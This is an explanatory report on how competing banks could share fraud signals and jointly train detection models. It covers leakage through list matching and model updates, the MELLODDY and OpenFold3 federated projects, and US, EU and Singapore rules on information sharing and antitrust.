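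A match still tells Bank A that Bank C has flagged the company. If Bank C shuffles Bank A's codes before returning them, Bank A learns only how many companies match, but it can sometimes use that number to work out which ones. Suppose Bank A submits 1,000 companies it wants as customers and finds that Bank C has flagged one of them. It can identify the company in ten more queries by repeatedly halving the list and checking which half contains the match. Bank A can also check a particular company by submitting a list with just that name. The method doesn't check that Bank A has flagged the companies it submits, so the consortium would need to limit how often members can ask, set a minimum list length, or add noise to the count. The number of codes Bank C sends also reveals how many companies it has flagged, unless it adds dummy entries.

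Even with these precautions, comparing lists of flagged companies finds nothing in the €60,000 case if only Bank C suspects the importer. To get a match, Bank B would have to submit the accounts that its customers pay, and the match would then reveal as much as an ordinary flag.

### What rival drug companies built

From 2019 to 2022, ten competing drug companies tested secure aggregation on a large scale in a project called MELLODDY. They trained models together to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. Their data covered more than 21 million molecules, according to *MELLODDY* (2022), and they regarded most of it as trade secrets because they had not yet patented the molecules.

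Each company kept its last layer of the model, which predicted the results of its own tests, and sent the coordinator updates only for the common part. A bank that did the same would withhold the updates that most directly reveal its fraud rate, although updates to the common part could still contain traces of it.

Oldenhof and colleagues report that an attacker could use a single company's update to tell with more than 90% accuracy whether a given molecule was in its data. MELLODDY rejected differential privacy because it made the models too inaccurate, and used secure aggregation with an extra mask known to all the companies but not to the coordinator. If the three banks each added a common mask of 200, the coordinator would see 727 instead of 127, and only the banks could subtract the 600. The project also left out the procedure for rebuilding missing masks, because all ten companies had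 to take part in every round.

Kerkouche and colleagues say secure aggregation takes little computing, but in MELLODDY the masks significantly increased both computing and communication. To reduce the load, the companies sent only a random selection of the entries in each update, with every company using the same selection. Computing for MELLODDY's third year cost about $1.2 million.

An outside security firm, Cirosec, audited the platform, and every company's own experts reviewed the findings and the code. After that, at least three companies had to approve any change to the software. An audit can find a flaw in the system, but it doesn't stop the finished model from revealing its training data. *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* (2024) tested that risk on other drug-discovery models and found that someone who could only query a model could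 identify molecules used to train it. Molecules from the rarer classes, often the most valuable, were especially exposed, and in a fraud model the rare class is confirmed fraud.

All ten companies got better models. Oldenhof and colleagues report a typical gain of 4% for classifying molecules and 2% for estimating the strength of an effect, measured as a share of the distance to a perfect score. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives the AUPRC of the companies' own models as 0.6 to 0.8. For a company that started at 0.70, a 4% gain would raise the AUPRC to 0.712, which is about as modest as the gains from joint training on synthetic payments. The range of molecules for which the companies' models could make confident predictions also grew by 10%.

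The gains were larger for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug, which matter whatever disease a company works on. But the companies that contributed the most data got little back, according to a former AstraZeneca scientist quoted in *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026). A consortium has the same problem with a large bank that already detects fraud well. Eli Lilly's TuneLab, which lets other companies use its models if they help train them, tries to avoid one-sided partnerships by interviewing applicants. It had accepted about 50 of more than 600 by April 2026.

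A newer project shows that the gains can be larger when public data is scarce. Apheris (2025), a Berlin software company, announced that AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson would train OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules attached to them. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda later joined. Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports that the five companies used 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%.

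Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* reports that the joint model also beat every model trained on one company's data. A company would want to know the size of that lead before joining, but the page gives a figure only for the lead over the best public model, 10 to 11 points. Apheris supplies the technology and so has an interest in the result. It says that it attacks the trained models to confirm that they don't leak, but gives no success rates for these attacks. The companies own the finished model by contract. At least three of the five seem satisfied, since AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, on how tightly molecules bind to proteins.

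The companies had to check their data themselves because nobody could inspect it centrally. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes how they agreed on a common format and quality thresholds, tested their data locally and discussed any discrepancies. Banks would have to do the same with their definitions of fraud.

### Bad updates are hidden too

With secure aggregation, the coordinator can't tell that Bank C left 0.20 out of its update in the earlier example, because it sees only the total, which fell from 1.27 to 1.07. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that most defences against harmful updates discard or limit unusual ones, which requires seeing each update separately. They know of two exceptions, but both allow members to send only the direction in which each parameter should move, which slows training. Penalties for straying from the average and rewards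 for accurate risk scores also require someone to know what each bank sent.

Oldenhof and colleagues assumed that no drug company would sabotage the model, since manipulated data could harm its own model more than anyone else's. That reasoning is less convincing for a bank that alters its update after training, because the bank can add the missing 0.20 back to its own copy. MELLODDY partly addressed this problem by having the companies use audited software.

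Rewarding members for what they contribute is also harder. The coordinator could train the model with and without Bank C to see how much its data helps, but comparing the two models would reveal something about Bank C. Detecting sabotage involves the same conflict. Kerkouche and colleagues' attack can identify members that hold a particular image, and it can also identify members that deliberately damage the model, which it found more easily. The sabotage in their tests was crude, such as reversing the whole update, and a bank that scaled its update by 0.8 would probably be much harder to find.

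A bank can use a cryptographic proof to show that its hidden update is no longer than an agreed limit without revealing the update. This stops any member from overwhelming the others with an extremely large update, but an update scaled down by a fifth would still pass easily.

Each bank can test the shared model on its own confirmed cases before using it. If the model has suddenly become worse, the banks know that something is wrong but not who caused it. To prepare for this, the consortium could require members to keep their masks for a few months. An auditor who suspected Bank C would take the 915 it sent, add back the masks of 835 and 290, and get 2,040, which becomes 40. Banks A and B also have these masks, so Bank C couldn't lie about them. The auditor would then know that Bank C had contributed 0.40, but would still have to rerun Bank C's training to find out whether that was the honest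 figure.

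## What the law permits, protects and forbids

The law can forbid and punish a bank's misuse of information it was entitled to receive, which cryptography can't prevent. The law also determines whether banks may exchange customer data at all. Recent American guidance mainly protects the sender from lawsuits, which reduces one risk of sharing but doesn't change what rivals can infer.

Suppose Bank C would send 400 flags a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a lawsuit that costs €250,000. The expected legal cost is €100,000 a year. Suppose rivals could also estimate Bank C's fraud rate from the flags and take business worth another €100,000. If taking part is worth €150,000 to Bank C, it stays out. A safe harbour, a rule that protects firms from liability if they meet certain conditions, might cut the legal cost to €20,000. Bank C would then join, and its rivals would learn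 its fraud rate. If that leak cost €140,000, Bank C would stay out even with the safe harbour.

### Section 314(b) in the United States

Section 314(b) of the US PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets financial institutions tell each other about people and companies they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. An institution that follows the rules is not liable for sharing the information or for failing to tell the customer, according to the law firm McDermott's note *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026).

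The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, runs the scheme. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 registered institutions. Institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports with the authorities that year, and about 65,480 of them, or 1.4%, mentioned section 314(b). Only about 1,690 institutions mentioned it. Actual use is probably higher, because FinCEN encourages institutions to mention the section but doesn't require it.

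Many banks doubted that Section 314(b) covered fraud. Others evidently used it for fraud anyway, since fraud already accounts for most of the information that banks share under it, according to Pape's *9/11 inspired counterterrorism. Now we have counter-fraud* (2026). On 12 June 2026, FinCEN updated its fact sheet to settle the question. The Treasury Department announced that institutions may share information about suspected fraud with any other eligible institution. They don't have to trace any stolen money first. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* explains that a suspicion of fraud is enough because fraud is one of the crimes whose proceeds criminals launder.

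If the banks in the €60,000 case were American, Bank C could warn Bank B as follows.

1. Both banks register with FinCEN, and Bank C takes reasonable steps to confirm that Bank B has done so.
2. Bank C suspects that the company's payments involve fraud or laundering. It doesn't need proof.
3. Bank C sends the details by phone, in writing or through an electronic platform, while the money is still moving.
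4. Bank B keeps the information secure. It may use it to detect and report suspicious activity, to comply with anti-laundering rules, or to decide whether to keep an account or make a payment.
5. If either bank files a suspicious activity report, it can't show the report to the other or reveal that it exists, unless the two are preparing or have filed a joint report.

FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020), which the June update replaced, already listed the rules on registration, secrecy and purpose. It also allowed a company that isn't a financial institution to run an association of members, so a technology company could coordinate a consortium.

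The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gives examples of what banks may share in its *Notification* (2026), including video footage, IP addresses and logins to one account from distant places. Sidley's *Beyond AML*, another law firm's note, adds alerts from monitoring systems and decisions to open or close accounts, along with the research behind them. This material would help Bank B find the gang, but it would also be among the most useful information for a rival trying to learn how Bank C's detector works.

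The limits on use prevent only some of the harm. Bank A's sales staff can't use Bank C's flag on a builder as a reason to approach that builder. But Bank A may put what it learns into its own monitoring system, so copying a useful detection rule appears to be a permitted use. The law doesn't stop shared information from strengthening a rival, and it even encourages the behaviour that leads to this.

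Each warning can also go to many recipients. The OCC points out that a bank may share information even if it has no reason to think the information concerns the recipient's customers. This makes sense for a new type of scam, which any bank might encounter next. But if the message names a customer, it can reach competitors that would otherwise never have heard that Bank C serves that company.

McDermott explains that the safe harbour covers sharing with foreign recipients only in limited situations, such as when the recipient is subject to American anti-laundering rules. In the €60,000 case, Bank C might get no protection for warning the foreign bank that received the wire.

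### What banks still want from Congress

On 9 July 2026, the OCC and the FDIC (2026), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, encouraged banks to take part in information sharing under Section 314(b). The Federal Reserve's *Guidance Clarifying Fraud-Related Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* (2026), a letter from the same day, repeated that participation is voluntary.

FinCEN's broader reading of the safe harbour did not change the statute. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, notes that the statute's safe harbour covers money laundering and terrorist financing, not fraud itself. No court has tested FinCEN's reading, and a later administration could withdraw it. Stipano adds that customers can still sue if they believe a bank wrongly disclosed their information. The Bank Policy Institute,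 which represents large banks, therefore wants Congress to write a clear safe harbour. The American Bankers Association also supports more sharing within industries and with law enforcement, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

The TRACE Act, a draft law that a House subcommittee discussed in March 2026, would address both leakage and lawsuits. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the draft would amend two privacy and credit-reporting laws to let institutions disclose data solely to prevent fraud, and would ban using that data for marketing or underwriting. The marketing ban targets poaching, and the underwriting ban could reduce the fear that other lenders will pull out. These were the two likely motives behind the distorted ratings in Argentina.

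The draft has some support in both parties. American Banker's *Inside the $16.6B fight to stop America's scam epidemic* reports that a Democrat sponsored it and that Barr, a Republican, backed its aim of protecting sharing between banks. According to Orrick (2026), a House Republican staff report in July urged Congress and regulators to remove barriers to sharing, and endorsed a separate bill that would give banks more freedom to hold suspicious funds.

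### Narrower gateways in Europe and Singapore

The main European rule is Article 75 of the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), which applies from 10 July 2027. A partnership can operate in one country or across borders, and public authorities can join. Deloitte notes that lawyers, accountants, estate agents and casinos can take part too. This lets more parties see the shared information, but an estate agent is unlikely to compete with a bank for its business clients.

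Supervisors must check a partnership before it starts work. Its members may share detailed information, including their own analysis of a customer's risk, but only about some customers, mainly those with a higher risk of money laundering and those about whom a bank needs more information to judge the risk. Bank of Cyprus' *EU Article 75* predicts that this restriction will limit sharing to a small percentage of account holders. The restriction protects honest customers' privacy and hides most of each bank's client list from its rivals.

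Members must keep a record of every exchange and assess the information themselves before they act on it. They may share an algorithm's output only if the process had adequate human oversight, so a bank probably couldn't let its model send flags unsupervised.

Article 75 fits the sharing of flags better than it fits federated learning. A model update depends on the records of all the bank's customers, most of whom are low-risk. If the update counts as information about them, the partnership may have no right to share it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on how likely someone is to extract that data from it.

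The European Commission's 2023 proposal for new payment services rules is narrower. It would let payment firms exchange a payee's account identifier when they have sufficient evidence of fraud. Complaints about the same payee from two customers of one firm would be enough. Such a message reveals little about a bank's detection methods, because the evidence comes from victims, but the message may come late. In the €60,000 case, the pensioner's complaint alone wouldn't automatically be enough for Bank A to share the identifier of the account at Bank B.

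The EU's Council and Parliament reached a provisional agreement on these rules in November 2025. The Council's announcement described exchanging fraud data as a duty, whereas the original proposal only permitted it. Payment firms will have a transition period before the rules apply.

Singapore's COSMIC limits sharing by purpose and risk. It initially covered only the misuse of companies, the misuse of trade finance and the financing of weapons proliferation. A bank can share a customer's information only if the customer shows several warning signs and crosses a set threshold. The law protects banks that share in good faith and with reasonable care.

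In the earlier example, Bank A could work out Bank C's private threshold from ten flags. If the regulator sets a common threshold for all the banks, there is no private threshold to work out, though the number of flags still reveals something about Bank C's customers. The regulator also sees every message, which neither Article 75 nor section 314(b) requires.

| | Section 314(b) | Article 75 | EU payment rules (2023 proposal) | COSMIC at launch |
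|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force; fraud guidance updated in June 2026 | Applies from July 2027 | Provisional deal in November 2025 | Running since April 2024 |
| Members | Registered financial institutions | Businesses with anti-laundering duties, and authorities | Payment firms | Six banks |
| When a member may share | It suspects fraud or laundering | Mainly when a customer's risk is high or unclear | It has sufficient evidence of fraud | A customer crosses the threshold |
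| What it may share | Almost anything except suspicious activity reports | Customer details, transactions and risk analysis | The payee's account identifier | Details relevant to three kinds of crime |

### When leakage helps every bank

Leakage usually harms the bank whose secrets get out. But if all the banks know each other's secrets, they may compete less, which harms their customers.

Suppose Banks A and C both charge restaurants high fees for card payments, and each earns €10 million a year from them. If Bank C quietly cuts its fees, it earns €14 million a year until Bank A notices. Bank A then cuts its own fees, and both earn €5 million for a year before fees recover. If Bank A takes two years to notice, Bank C gains an extra €8 million and then loses €5 million, so it profits from cutting its fees. If Bank A notices in three months, Bank C gains only €1 million before it loses €5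 million, so it keeps its fees high.

Property inference could shorten the delay by showing that Bank C's data suddenly includes more restaurants. The two banks wouldn't need to agree on anything. In Ni and colleagues' payoff formula, the price of leaked information, κ, could become negative, because each bank benefits from being watched by the other. The members would then have no reason to pay for noise or encryption, and their customers wouldn't know anything was wrong.

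### Europe's rules on exchanging information

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how the Commission applies the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements to exchanges of information. Broadly, information is commercially sensitive if it reduces a rival's uncertainty about how a firm will act in the market. Firms that exchange their planned prices can break the law even if nobody proves that customers paid more. In less obvious cases, the Commission looks at the likely effects. It is more concerned if the market has only a few similar firms, and if the information is recent, specific to one firm and exchanged often.

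The guidelines cover raw data, processed data and results calculated from data, as well as exchanges through a third party or a shared algorithm. So a bank can't avoid them just by sending parameters instead of records. The Commission suggests that members of a data pool should normally see only their own information and the combined results, with an independent party handling the rest. Secure aggregation follows the same principle, but in a consortium of two or three banks, the combined result can still reveal one bank's information.

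An exchange that restricts competition can still be lawful if the firms show that it brings benefits they couldn't get in a less restrictive way, that customers receive a fair share of those benefits, and that enough competition remains. Better fraud detection is a plausible benefit, but the banks would find it harder to justify seeing each other's separate updates if the sum of those updates would have produced the same model. Even when firms have a legal duty to share information, the Commission expects them to exchange no more than the duty requires.

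Two EU cases show when lenders may share data. In Asnef-Equifax (2006), the Court of Justice considered a Spanish register of borrowers' debts. It held that such a register doesn't normally restrict competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify each other from it, and all lenders have access on equal terms. In 2024, the Court considered Portuguese banks that had exchanged lending figures and loan terms, including planned changes. It held that such an exchange can be unlawful without proof of its effects.

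Many flags identify the bank that sent them, so they would not meet the Spanish register's standard unless the consortium hid the sender. Equal access also conflicts with some remedies for competitive costs. Colin-Mourre and colleagues' contract gives smaller firms fewer records, and Chen and colleagues' method keeps direct competitors out of each other's groups. A small bank could complain that large banks were using either arrangement to hold it back.

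### American antitrust law and RealPage

American courts usually weigh the benefits of an information exchange against its harm to competition. In its 1978 Gypsum decision, the Supreme Court identified the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as important factors.

Firms used to have more specific advice. Under a government policy statement on health care, which other industries also relied on, the authorities would normally not challenge a survey if a third party collected the data, the data was more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm accounted for more than 25% of it. The consortium of Banks A, B and C would not meet most of these conditions, because it has only three members, Bank A holds half of the records, and the updates reflect current payments.

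The Justice Department withdrew the statement in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In December 2024, both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which dated from 2000. The withdrawals left a consortium's lawyers without official limits to follow when designing data sharing, but they didn't make sharing illegal.

The Justice Department's case against RealPage is the closest guide to its view of shared models. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that the software used private data from competing landlords and helped them keep rents high. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software wouldn't be allowed to use competitors' non-public data when recommending a rent. RealPage could train its models on non-public data only if the data was at least 12 months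 old, and the models wouldn't be allowed to estimate differences between areas smaller than a state. A court-appointed monitor would check that RealPage complies.

The settlement treats training on rivals' data as a separate concern, even if a landlord who uses the software never sees anyone else's records. It is about rents, not fraud scores, and doesn't bind banks. Delaying shared data by 12 months would destroy much of a fraud consortium's value, because a gang would have abandoned its mule accounts long before then. The consortium's best defence is that its model doesn't set prices, but that defence would be much weaker if members used the joint risk scores to decide loan rates or account fees.

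### Are flags and model updates commercially sensitive?

No published decision seems to address this question. The answer probably depends on what a rival can infer, so the attacks on model updates matter to lawyers as well as engineers. The ratings below apply the Commission's factors to the evidence from those attacks and from lending.

| What a bank shares | What a competitor could learn | Likely sensitivity |
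|---|---|---|
| A confirmed mule account | That the bank dealt with a criminal | Low |
| An early flag on a business customer | Who the customer is and that the bank has doubts | Moderate |
| A risk score for every customer | Which customers the bank considers safe | High |
| Its current fraud rate | Part of its costs, and trouble in a new business line | Moderate to high |
| Its own model update | Possibly its fraud rate and changes in its customers | Moderate to high in a small consortium |
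| The sum of many banks' updates | Little about any one bank | Low |

Section 314(b) might protect some of these exchanges from antitrust claims in the United States, because a qualifying institution is not liable "under any law or regulation of the United States" for the disclosure. The institution must be sharing the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, so the section would not protect banks that used the flags to agree on fees. It is also unclear whether a model update qualifies, because most of the payments behind it are innocent and the OCC's examples don't include model updates.

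### Choosing the rules

A voluntary scheme lets a bank limit leakage by staying out or sharing less data. A duty to share removes that protection, and banks may respond by sending worse reports, as some Argentine lenders did. A narrow duty to report confirmed mule accounts would be easier to enforce than a duty to send risk scores, and would reveal less about a bank's methods.

American banks may come under growing pressure to take part in a voluntary scheme. Sidley suggests that the FDIC's letter could lead examiners to look more closely at banks' sharing policies, and McDermott leaves open whether examiners will come to expect participation. A bank that overreports to satisfy its examiner would leak more information, because even a weak flag reveals something about a customer.

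A consortium can reduce leakage to rivals by restricting who receives each message. It could send a flag that names the customer only to banks that have dealt with the account, and tell everyone about the general pattern without naming the customer or the sender. Section 314(b) allows wider sharing, but members can agree on a stricter rule by contract. However, a gang could then open an account at a bank that hasn't received the flag.

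Purpose limits work only if someone can detect a breach. Suppose Bank A receives flags on 400 honest companies that aren't its customers, and its sales staff call 12 of them within a month. If they normally call 1% of similar companies in a month, an auditor would expect about four calls. Twelve or more would happen by chance only about once in a thousand months. Article 75 requires the record of who received each flag that this test needs, but not the access to Bank A's sales records. Banks can also keep flags away from their sales staff, though this would be hard if one manager were responsible for both sales and the team that handles flags.

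Such an audit would have trouble catching subtler uses. If Bank A's managers learn that Bank C's fraud rate has doubled and decide not to cut their fees, no log would record the reason. It is safer not to give them the figure. Giving auditors every member's data also carries the same risks as using a trusted intermediary.

Delays like the one in the RealPage settlement suit information about the banks better than warnings about criminals. A consortium could send warnings within minutes but release fraud totals only a year later, combined across all members. Model updates are harder to divide this way, because the same numbers can contain both the pattern of a new scam and traces of a bank's current fraud rate.
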